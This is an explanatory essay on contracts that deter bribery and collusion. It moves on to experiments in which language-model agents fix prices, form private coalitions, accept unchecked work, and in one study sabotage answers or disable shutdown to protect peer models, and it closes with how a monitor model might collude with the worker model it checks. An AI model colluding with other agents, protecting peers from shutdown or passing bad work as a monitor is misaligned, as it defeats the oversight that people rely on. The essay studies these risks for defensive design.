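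Secret wages can also increase bribery if inspectors differ in how much taking a bribe troubles them. Suppose an inspector's unease is equivalent to losing between 0 and 100 in pay, and the chance that this amount is less than *x* is (*x*/100)². Most inspectors are therefore fairly scrupulous, but the factory can't tell which. If they all earn 10, the factory's best bribe is 70, which 36 per cent of them accept. If half earn nothing and half earn 20, 37 per cent accept the same bribe. Lowering half the wages adds more bribe-takers than raising the other half removes, so the agency should pay everyone the same.

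Let *F* now be the distribution of this unease. Ortner and Chassang prove that random wages do better than a fixed wage if *F* is concave between zero and the penalty, and worse if it is convex, as in the example. Random wages also do better whenever the factory's best bribe against a fixed wage is at most half the penalty.

An agency is unlikely to know how its inspectors' consciences vary, but if it already pays a mixture of wages, it can learn from their reports whether changing the mixture would reduce dumping. Suppose most inspectors earn 10 and a few earn 0 or 20. All three groups visit the same kinds of factory and receive the same offers, so a higher rate of reports means that bribes fail more often. Inspectors on 0 report dumping on 4 visits in 100, those on 10 on 6, and those on 20 on 9. The average rate for the lowest- and highest-paid groups is 6.5, which is higher than the middle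 group's 6. Moving a few more inspectors from the middle wage to the two extremes, in equal numbers, would therefore reduce dumping.

This works only for small changes, and after each one the agency must wait for factories to adjust before it compares the groups again. Comparing total reports before and after a reform would be misleading, because reports could fall because of either less dumping or more bribery.

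### A deal that only the wrong partner accepts

An agency with secret wages still pays to prevent bribery. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) shows that a principal who also controls the agent's pay may be able to prevent it at no cost. The approach draws on George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which owners of bad cars, or lemons, are the most eager to sell. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones fear getting a lemon at any price, so trade breaks down. A principal can create the same fear when people negotiate a bribe.

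One of their examples can be illustrated with a city that must repair a bridge. Either the deck or the foundations are faulty, with equal probability, and only a contractor and an engineer know which. If the city repairs the wrong part, the contractor gains 10 from the extra work. Suppose the city asks both of them which part is faulty and pays according to their answers, without any secrets. To stop them from lying when the deck is faulty, it must pay them at least 10 more in total for blaming the deck than for blaming the foundations. To stop them from lying when the foundations are faulty, it must pay them at least 10 more in total for blaming the foundations. No set of payments can meet both conditions.

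Instead, the city tosses a coin and tells only the engineer how it landed. If the two reports differ, both of them pay a large fine. If the reports agree, the payments are:

| Coin | Both blame | Contractor receives | Engineer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Deck | 11 | −5.5 |
| Heads | Foundations | −11 | 5.5 |
| Tails | Deck | −11 | 5.5 |
| Tails | Foundations | 11 | −5.5 |

Suppose the deck is faulty and the contractor offers the engineer a bribe to blame the foundations. If the coin landed heads, she gains 11 from the lie and accepts any bribe. But the lie then leaves him with −1 instead of 11, even before he pays the bribe. If it landed tails, the lie costs her 11, so she wants a bribe above 11. He would pay it, because the lie would give him 21 instead of −11.

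The would-be briber doesn't know which engineer he is facing. A bribe below 11 would attract only the engineer who costs him money, and a bribe above 11 would attract both, but the lie is worth only 10 to him on average. No bribe is profitable, so both tell the truth, and each breaks even on average.

von Negenborn and Pollrich prove this in general. Any outcome that a principal could achieve if the supervisor's information were public is also achievable when only the supervisor and the agent have it and they can collude. The supervisor earns no rent, however much she knows. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, by contrast, a supervisor who knew the workshop's exact costs was useless. The proof also allows for an outside organiser of the kind that Laffont and Martimort imagined, who must persuade the supervisor to reveal her secret. It does not rule out other equilibria in which the two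 collude.

The result requires that the colluders cannot make the bribe depend on what they are later paid. Suppose the contractor could promise the engineer 15 if the city pays him 11, and she could promise him 20 if he loses 11. She would then agree to lie only after tails, which is when he wants her to. Von Negenborn and Pollrich argue that such promises are often impractical, for example if an employee gets a single wage for several tasks, or if the reward is a better chance of promotion.

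The scheme can still cost the principal little if limited liability protects only the supervisor or only the agent. A supervisor who can't pay fines must receive a bonus in some cases, but the principal can make these cases so rare that her average bonus is close to zero. As these cases become rarer, the agent's penalty must grow without limit, because he would otherwise ignore such a small risk. If the agent can't pay, the principal can instead tell him the secret and make the supervisor bear the penalty. Von Negenborn and Pollrich have no general solution for cases where neither can pay much.

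Rare bonuses also work if the supervisor dislikes risk, since she is rarely exposed to it, but they require the agent to be indifferent to risk.

The scheme can work even if the supervisor and agent collude about whether to sign the contract, as long as the supervisor learns her secret before they first talk. If the contractor and engineer could make a binding agreement before the coin toss, they would agree to lie however it landed, and gain 10 on average.

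### Secretly telling a worker to shirk

In these schemes the supervisor learns the truth without effort. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) considers how to motivate a monitor whose observations take effort and are private. In one example, a restaurant owner, Ann, employs Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can claim to have found one without checking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check. She can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

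The same method can also motivate a worker. In another of Rahman's examples, Robinson monitors Friday, and effort costs each of them 1. Suppose the owner secretly tells Friday to work on nine days in ten and to shirk on the other. When the owner asks Robinson to monitor, he pays him 1.11 for correctly reporting that Friday worked and 10 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked. Honest monitoring earns Robinson 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of his effort. He also earns 1 on average if he doesn't look and always gives the same report, whichever it is. Slightly higher payments therefore make him prefer to look.

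Friday gets a bonus only if he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did. If Robinson monitors one day in ten, a bonus of 10 compensates Friday for his effort. The owner loses output on days when Friday is told to shirk. Making these days rarer reduces the loss, but Robinson's reward for spotting them must then rise, to 100 if they come up one day in a hundred. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid the loss by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as wearing socks of a different colour.

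Organisations often test monitors this way. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would turn the wallets in. Companies that pay people online to check images mix in some images whose quality they already know.

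Robinson and Friday can defeat the scheme by talking. If Friday reveals what the owner told him to do, Robinson can repeat it without looking and still collect his reward. Friday can then shirk every day and still receive his bonus, as long as Robinson reports that he worked when he was supposed to. Rahman replies that nothing binds Friday to tell the truth, so Robinson may ignore what he says. Rahman also gives a different set of payments under which Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth. But he concedes that no payments can stop Robinson from buying the information. He argues that a collusion-proof contract is possible with a second worker.

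A false image on a baggage scanner is less vulnerable to collusion because no worker knows about it, so the inspector would need to buy the information from whoever runs the test.

### An arbitrator whom both colluders trust

Colluders may also turn to an arbitrator they both trust, such as a criminal organisation that can enforce their deal. Each can tell the arbitrator a secret without revealing it to the other colluder. Stapenhurst and Clausen look for the cheapest scheme that prevents bribery without fines, even when the colluders have such an arbitrator.

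In their example, a developer will make 10 million pounds from a hotel unless an auditor reveals evidence that it would harm wildlife. She can destroy the evidence but not forge it. The regulator could reward her with slightly more than 10 million for revealing it, but can spend less by tossing a coin and telling only her the result. If she reveals the evidence, the regulator pays her 5 million after heads or pays the developer 10 million after tails. If the developer offers her less than 5 million to hide the evidence, she accepts only after tails, when he would have received 10 million anyway. If he offers at least 5 million, she always accepts, but he keeps no more than the 5 million he could expect without a deal. The scheme costs 7.5 million on average, plus a token amount to break ties.

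The regulator can pay even less by giving both of them secrets. It privately gives each a random number between 0 and 1. If the evidence comes out, either one wins slightly more than 10 million if their number is at least twice the other's. Each has a one in four chance of winning, so the regulator pays about 5 million on average.

Suppose they consider hiding the evidence and splitting the 10 million equally. Someone with a number close to 1 refuses, because she would win about half the time by refusing, which is worth slightly more than 5 million. Someone with the next-highest number then knows that anyone still willing to make the deal has a lower number, and refuses for the same reason. This continues until nobody accepts.

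*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) gives a short proof that no other split works either. Suppose the auditor's share is *s*, and the highest numbers at which she and the developer would accept are *A* and *D*. If her number is *A*, her probability of winning against a developer who is willing to deal is *A*/(2*D*), so *s* must exceed that. By the same reasoning, his share, 1 − *s*, must exceed *D*/(2*A*). Multiplying the two conditions gives *s*(1 − *s*) > 1/4, which is impossible.

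An arbitrator can get around this. The auditor and developer tell the arbitrator their numbers, and the auditor hides the evidence only if neither would win. The arbitrator pays each of them 1 million in advance and takes the profit when the developer builds the hotel. Neither gains by lying, because a false number can't win a prize. On average, the auditor and developer receive about 3.5 million each instead of 2.5 million, and the arbitrator makes 3 million.

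To prevent this, the regulator replaces the rule that the winner's number must be twice the other's with a random one. It draws a third number between 0 and 1 and hides it from everyone. A player wins only if their number, multiplied by the hidden one, is still at least as high as the other player's. The arbitrator can no longer predict whether anyone will win. Almost any number now has some chance of winning, so both players are tempted to exaggerate theirs to make the arbitrator let the evidence come out. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that paying them to be honest would cost the arbitrator more than the deal is worth.

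This version also costs about 5 million, and they prove that no scheme without fines can prevent every such deal for less. They also calculate the minimum cost when fewer people have secrets:

| Who receives a secret | Lowest average payment when evidence comes out |
|---|---|
| Nobody | £10 million |
| One person, with two possible messages | £7.5 million |
| One person, with any number of possible messages | £6.3 million |
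| Both people | £5 million |

If more people have to agree to hide the evidence, the cost falls further. With five people, it is 2 million.

One drawback is that the regulator may pay a developer whose project was harmful. Suppose the developer can spend 2 million to protect the wildlife, which lowers the chance of damaging evidence from 35 to 10 per cent. He will do so only if he expects to receive no more than 2.1 million when evidence comes out, but the scheme gives him about 2.5 million. The regulator can solve this by making high numbers less likely for the developer and more likely for the auditor, which raises the total cost by only 1 per cent. A harder problem is that the proof does not allow for an arbitrator who uses violence or punishes people for refusing a bribe.

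### Broken promises, leaks and repeated visits

A principal may be tempted to cheat on its own random draw. Since factories can't see inspectors' wages, the environmental agency could pay every inspector nothing. Once factories came to expect this, a small bribe would be enough to get away with dumping. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the agency first set a total wage budget and then divide it among the inspectors, so that it can't save money by paying one of them less.

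The agency could also pay all inspectors the same but check some more closely than others. This would avoid unequal pay, which honest inspectors might resent enough to become more willing to take bribes.

If the deck is faulty four times in five, heads costs the city 3.3 on average and tails earns it 3.3, so the city is tempted to cheat by announcing tails. It can remove this temptation by lowering the engineer's basic pay by 3.3 after heads and raising it by 3.3 after tails. This doesn't affect which bribes she would accept, because she receives the basic pay whatever she reports.

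Leaks are harder to deal with. An inspector who earns 40 would like to show the factory her payslip, because the factory would then have to offer her a bribe of more than 40. If every inspector could prove her wage, the factory would pay each one just enough for her to accept, an average of 15.3, and keep 34.7 of the 50 it saved by dumping. A fixed wage of 50 is more expensive but needs no secrecy. Closer checks may be easier to keep secret than wages, since they needn't appear in a contract the inspector could show anyone.

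In the game with random numbers, Stapenhurst and Clausen would give each player a set of decoy numbers, so that showing someone a number proves nothing. Players must also look at their own numbers and accept any prize they win, because otherwise they could protect their deal by agreeing not to look or to refuse the money. Whoever runs the game could also take bribes. Cryptography might replace that person, but existing methods for playing poker without a dealer don't stop players from proving to each other what they hold.

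The principal's own actions can also reveal what a monitor reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an agent who can retaliate against likely informers. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from an intervention that someone reported him. They find that the principal must tie its response less closely to the reports, even though it then uses less of what it learns. This should make it harder for someone who paid a bribe to tell whether the monitor kept her word.

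Repeated visits can reveal a secret wage even if nobody leaks it. Suppose the agency detects destroyed evidence only half the time, and the same inspector keeps coming back. The factory can dump waste once and offer her a token bribe, at no cost on average. If she accepts, it knows that her wage is close to zero. Unless the agency catches her, the factory can do the same on her next visit and gain almost 50. The factory couldn't use this knowledge if the agency drew a new wage before each visit or sent a different inspector.

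Repetition can also undermine schemes that draw new secrets each time. Stapenhurst and Clausen keep costs low by making the gain from refusing a bribe very small, so a reputation for accepting deals could easily be worth more than that gain. They suggest assigning auditors at random or combining several projects into one game.

Laboratory evidence supports the premise that pay affects whether officials take bribes. In an experiment by van Veldhuizen, experienced officials on low wages accepted 91 per cent of bribes, while those on high wages accepted 38 per cent. But the wages were not secret, so the result doesn't show how people behave when they have to guess what an official earns.

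Undercover policing is closer to the theory. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. Ortner and Chassang compare the officers to a highly paid minority of inspectors who refuse small bribes. The arrests fit their model, in which some offenders risk offering a small bribe and get caught. The arrests also show that the risk of meeting an undercover officer had not deterred these contractors, who may not have known about it.

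## Experiments on collusion among AI agents

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn by trial and error, without exchanging messages, to charge more than the competitive price. Language models have since done the same without any training for the task. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. One version of the instructions stressed protecting profits, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival can raise sales. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo, Li and colleagues, recounts that the wording affected how high prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level.

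### Patience and repeated sales

Keppo and colleagues had copies of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters sell the same product, which cost $1 a unit to supply. In each round, every seller normally saw its own results and its rivals' past prices, then set a new price. With two sellers who care only about the current round, the equilibrium price is $1.47. A monopolist would charge $1.92. The researchers ran each of ten conditions ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and measured how far prices ended above $1.47. These are eight of the conditions:

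| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two that value only the current round | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one that values only the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one of them a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one trial-and-error program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
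| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games, in which collusion lasts only if the colluders are patient and would notice cheating. But the agents' patience was only a number in their instructions, and each condition had only ten runs.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that five sellers fail to collude. However, they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so even the lowest of the five prices ended about 15 per cent above that price on average.

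A high price is not proof of collusion either. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried a similar market with GPT-6-Luna and found it unusable as a test. New sellers opened near the highest price they were shown, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding seller raised prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that auctions among language models end further from the competitive outcome than auctions among people, and treats collusion as one of several possible reasons.

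Starting the sellers near the competitive price helps rule out high opening guesses as the cause of collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used this setup with a DeepSeek model of only 7 billion parameters. The sellers began within five cents of the competitive price and still learned to collude over 300 rounds.

AI agents sometimes agree on prices explicitly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a business test and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This is a single case, but the agent's statements need less interpretation than price data.

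### A private channel between colleagues

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in teams of agents that, unlike sellers, are meant to cooperate. Their tasks included transferring hospital patients, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. The researchers tested 19 models. In the main experiment, two agents in each team had a private channel as well as the public one, and the researchers ran each of ten random set-ups twice.

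They measured collusion in two ways. They checked whether the pair came closer to its best possible reward than its teammates did, compared with teams that had no private channel. They also had another model, GPT-5.4, score the agents' messages from 0 to 5.

With ordinary instructions, the private channel gave the pair an advantage in 11 of the 19 models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, that number rose to 15. The message score rose by at least one point in only 2 models with ordinary instructions, but in 15 with the joint-reward instructions.

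Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but a rise in 11 of 19 models is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about one time in three. The pair also had more room to communicate than its teammates, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of privacy.

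The evidence is much stronger that agents will try to collude when told to, although they don't always follow through. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more often if they included the agent that controlled shared resources.

### Whether colluders must be alike

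If similar agents collude more easily, a principal could protect itself by mixing them. Evidence on whether this works is divided. In Keppo and colleagues' market, pairing a language model with a trial-and-error program prevented stable collusion. They also cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors used it. But pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely lowered the price, although the two took more than twice as long to settle on it. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

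*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested models from different companies. Two firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and the market then set the prices. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one good mostly to the other. The researchers graded the collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialisation and the concentration of sales with the one-round equilibrium.

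The experiments paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. Without any rules against collusion, the average grade was 2.98 for identical pairs and 3.22 for mixed ones. With 15 runs per pairing, that difference is too small to suggest that mixing models makes collusion worse, but there is no sign that mixing reduces it.

Mixing different models did reduce collusion in Tan, Olhava and colleagues' *More than Independent* (2026). Copies of a model took a quiz in which each had only some of the answers. They could all write to a shared wiki but had instructions not to share answers. The researchers measured collusion as the share of missing answers that a copy got right after reading what another copy had written. Across five models, with 100 games for most group sizes, this share rose from an average of 17 per cent with 2 copies to 56 per cent with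 128. When the researchers mixed copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, the group colluded less than the average for the two models alone, weighted by the number of copies of each.

A larger group has more copies that might give a particular answer, so the rate can rise without any copy becoming less honest. The difference between the two studies of mixing may come from what the agents could observe. Firms in a repeated market see each other's choices and can adjust to a partner that thinks differently. The copies in the quiz couldn't arrange anything beforehand, so they depended much more on making similar choices.

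### Bans and fines

The simplest way to stop collusion is to forbid it, which Keppo and colleagues tried with GPT-5-mini in five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average without the instruction and $1.04 with it, barely above cost. A firm would hardly want an agent that gives up nearly all its profit. The same model also charged about $1.05 when told to care only about the current round, so it seems prone to cutting prices further than it should.

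A written ban had little overall effect in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market. The average grade was 3.10 over 90 runs without the ban and 3.02 over 90 runs with it. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini, the grade rose from 2.93 without the ban to 3.60 with it. GPT-5 Mini ignored this ban but obeyed the one in the other study to excess, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

Bans had mixed effects in the quiz as well. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16 copies, with and without the rule against sharing. The rule reduced collusion in eight models, made no clear difference in four and increased it in two. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 per cent of cases without the rule and never with it. Gemma 3 27B colluded in 73 per cent of cases with the rule, 11 percentage points more than without it.

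Fines worked better. In another 90 runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had a program watch the firms' output and respond to signs of market division with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Each firm received notice of its status every round. Like the random audits at the garages, the penalties were meant to make the expected punishment at least as large as the gain from colluding. All six pairings improved. The average grade fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent.

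In theory, the threat of fines under a collusion-proof contract is enough to prevent collusion, so nobody has to pay them. In this experiment, the program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the firms may partly have learned to score well on the measure of collusion rather than to collude less, because the program punished the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to grade collusion. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

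### Paying colluders to inform

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, studied robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins the system. If one of *n* colluders reports the group before it does any damage, the informer receives the deposits of the others. Informing therefore pays more than colluding if

(*n* − 1)*D*

exceeds what the agent would gain from the collusion. To discourage false accusations, anyone who makes a report must put up a second deposit, which they lose if the report turns out to be false.

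The researchers simulated ten agents competing for tasks worth 100 each, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Informers earned the most. Agents who made false reports earned about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest ones. But the researchers chose which agents would collude and which would inform, so these earnings mainly confirm the arithmetic of the rules.

With the randomness setting at zero and no deposit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all colluded every time. Gemini stopped at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. Stopping collusion required larger deposits when the randomness setting was higher. Removing the reward for informing, while keeping the deposits, raised ChatGPT's collusion rate from 53 to 67 per cent at a deposit of 500. Removing the informers' anonymity raised DeepSeek's rate from 63 to 85 per cent at a deposit of 1,000.

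Liu and colleagues also tried the scheme with two robot arms and a robot car. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of the profit to block the other arm. When the scheme was in place, the models said they would refuse to collude, and some offered to report it. The paper does not give the number of runs for this test. The scheme assumes that agents respond rationally to payoffs, and that the manager is honest and can tell whether a report is true.

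### After the reward stops

The experiments so far changed the incentives before or while collusion formed. Cahyono asked what happens if they change afterwards, using a task from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026) by Shi, Zhang and Yang. By Cahyono's account, they found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models, and it began either with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule.

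In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each check a piece of software for faults, then decide whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and each message can hold only 200, so the only way to obey is to reject everything. An agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. Since the work is usually sound, accepting it usually earns more points than rejecting it. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

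He saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where the pair had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions, for 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine of 10 points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
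| The same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped without notice, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cahyono reports that the unexplained fine had no significant effect. The fine may have been too small. If both pieces of work are sound, two agents who accept earn 20 points each, or 10 after the fine, while two who reject earn nothing. The fine therefore cancels what an agent gains from its own acceptance, but the pair still earns more by colluding. Individual and group incentives differ in the same way for the ticket inspector and the passenger. Only a fine above 20 points would have removed the joint gain.

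The agents kept colluding after hearing that the reward had stopped, which incentives can't explain. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and the agents' memory of the reward kept it going. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited the agents' memory to their last five episodes, and collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

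Once there was no reward, replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding because the newcomer always rejected unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its decisions, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. It formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, Cahyono cites earlier work that found collusion between trial-and-error pricing programs fragile when they met a new rival, because each program had adapted to a particular partner.

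Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memories intact. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and gave one agent in each pair faulty work. The other agent accepted it in 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Lifting the limit also removed the conflict between the rule and the reward, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would obey a rule if doing so lowered their reward.

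Collusion may also be less persistent in other pairs and tasks. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking software, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 after they were told that the reward had stopped.

### Referees outside the game

In most of these studies, the monitor could not join the collusion. A fixed program fined the firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, Liu and colleagues assumed an honest manager, and the model that graded messages for Nakamura and colleagues had no dealings with the agents. These results are therefore little evidence of how well a monitor would work if it might side with the model it checks. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in a pricing game in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading the models' stated reasoning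 is not enough of a safeguard on its own, but their conclusion also concerns what an independent reader could learn.

The rewards were also points or sums of money described to the models. None of the main experiments trained a model on those rewards, so they can't show what goals a monitor would have after such training.

Cahyono's agents checked each other's work, so his experiment is the closest to the case of a monitor. But each agent could be repaid by the other for being lenient, while a monitor that only checks may gain nothing from leniency. The agents also mostly accepted sound work, whereas a monitor does the most harm when it knowingly passes bad work.

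In another test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono had one agent admit that its answer might be wrong and ask its partner to accept it in return for an earlier acceptance. Partners with a history of collusion agreed in only 2 of the 27 cases where the answer was wrong. In a separate test, an auditor asked the agents whether they had received the complete log. A false yes would have saved the partner 10 points, but none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was false.

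## One untrusted AI model checking another

In a simpler arrangement than Cahyono's, one model only works and another only reviews. Suppose a company has a worker model write software and a monitor model approve each program or report a fault, while people check a few of the programs. The people are the principal, the worker is the agent and the monitor is the supervisor. The company doesn't fully trust either model, and the two may share flaws, especially if the monitor is a copy of the worker.

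Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that systems of AI agents pose principal-agent problems because the models have information that their principal lacks and may have goals of their own. But the economists' remedies work only under certain assumptions. Depending on the remedy, the supervisor must be indifferent to the outcome, bribes must lose value, the colluders must lack some information, the principal must keep its promises, or rewards must change behaviour.

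### A monitor that needs no bribe

The ticket inspector didn't care what the passenger paid, so the company only had to offer him more than the dinners were worth to him. Suppose the worker gains 20 points if the company releases a faulty program, and only a tenth of the value of any favour reaches the monitor. The worker's favours can then be worth at most 2 points to the monitor, so if the monitor is indifferent to the release, a reward of 2 points for reporting the fault is enough.

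Now suppose the monitor also wants the release and values it at 20 points. By reporting the fault, it gives up those 20 points as well as any favour, so the reward must be at least 22. In general, if the monitor values the release at *v*, the reward *R* must satisfy

*R* ≥ *v* + *k* × stake.

Blocking every favour makes *k* zero but does not change *v*. Even without a bribe, a promise or a message from the worker, the monitor will approve the faulty program unless the reward for rejecting it outweighs the aim the two models share.

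Two copies of a model don't always share an aim. If each wants a high score for itself, they are rivals. They share an aim only if both want the same outcome, such as the release of the program.

The company may also have no idea how large *v* is. The garage chain could work out a manager's stake because it had set his pay, but a model's aims emerge from training. If the company sets a very large reward to be safe and takes the monitor's word, the monitor gains by reporting faults that don't exist.

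Some experiments suggest that *v* can be above zero for the survival of other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal, for example by introducing errors into its answers or disabling a shutdown process. The researchers tentatively suggested that the models may be imitating the loyalty they find in human writing, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be showing "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). These scenarios put another model's existence at risk, so they are weak evidence about a monitor that only has to reject a piece of work.

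### What the worker could offer

A monitor that only reviews another model's work has little use for favours from that model, and the company can make favours harder to deliver by giving the two models no private channel or shared resources. The assumption that transfers between colluders are costly is therefore one of the easier ones to satisfy.

Two design choices would undo this. If the models swap roles, a worker can repay a lenient monitor by being lenient when it later reviews that model's program. If the developer trains both models on their combined score, any gain for the worker counts fully as a gain for the monitor, which has the same effect as a bribe that loses no value in transfer. The developer should therefore keep the monitor in its role and reward it separately.

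### Identical models with different information

Many proofs that rely on ignorance to hinder collusion assume that the colluders do not know each other's costs or values. Two copies of one model are unlikely to meet this assumption, because each can predict the other's behavior by considering what it would do itself.

But copies of a model can be given different information. A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Rauba and colleagues point out that the text in a model's window is private information unless someone passes it on. The company decides what goes into each window, so it can give the monitor the finished program without the worker's messages, erase both models' memories after every case, and give the monitor information the worker doesn't have.

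A company that controls what its AI models know, remember and can send each other is well placed to use schemes that keep potential colluders ignorant, such as secret wages and coin tosses. It can give different secrets to two copies of a model as easily as to two strangers. A human inspector might reveal her secret wage by showing the factory her payslip, but a monitor model with no channel to the worker model can't reveal its secret this way. Erasing the worker's memory between cases also stops it from learning the monitor's secret over time.

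Isolation also removes one cause of unintentional leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, presented either in a new conversation or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

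Models' bias toward their own work was strongest when the work was bad. When models rated code in a new conversation, they scored a working patch above a faulty one about 99 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 89 per cent when they wrote and rated a patch in the same response. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias by itself, so a copy of the model may be a fair judge if it starts with an empty context. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test monitors on fixed examples will overestimate how well the monitors judge their own work.

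However, isolating copies of a model doesn't make them different. Suppose a monitor misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. Two monitors whose mistakes are independent would both miss it 4% of the time. Two copies that make the same mistakes on the same programs would both miss it 20% of the time, however well the company separates them. Erasing a copy's memory also doesn't remove any aim it acquired in training.

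A monitor kept apart from the worker can miss faults that the worker's messages might have revealed. Showing the monitor everything doesn't fully solve this because, as Rauba and colleagues note, the full record may not fit into its context window, and models tend to lose information in long texts.

### Whether the models can rely on the principal

The garage chain had trouble keeping its promise to send an auditor, because the audits found nothing once everyone was honest. A company can keep such a promise more easily if a program chooses at random which cases people will check, though someone can still switch the program off to save money.

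Promises and threats in a model's instructions work only if the model believes them, whereas rewards in training change a model whether or not it expected them. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a model may be unsure whether it is facing a test or real use. They suggest that a principal might use this uncertainty to discipline the model or to identify a misaligned one.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment in which telling sellers that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both generally reduced collusion only slightly. When the instructions had hinted at collusion, telling sellers that someone would monitor their thoughts significantly increased it.

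### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this arrangement as a game. A solver answers a question and either behaves as the principal wants or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. An auditor then decides whether to send the answer for a thorough examination. In the simplest version of the game, this examination always reveals the truth.

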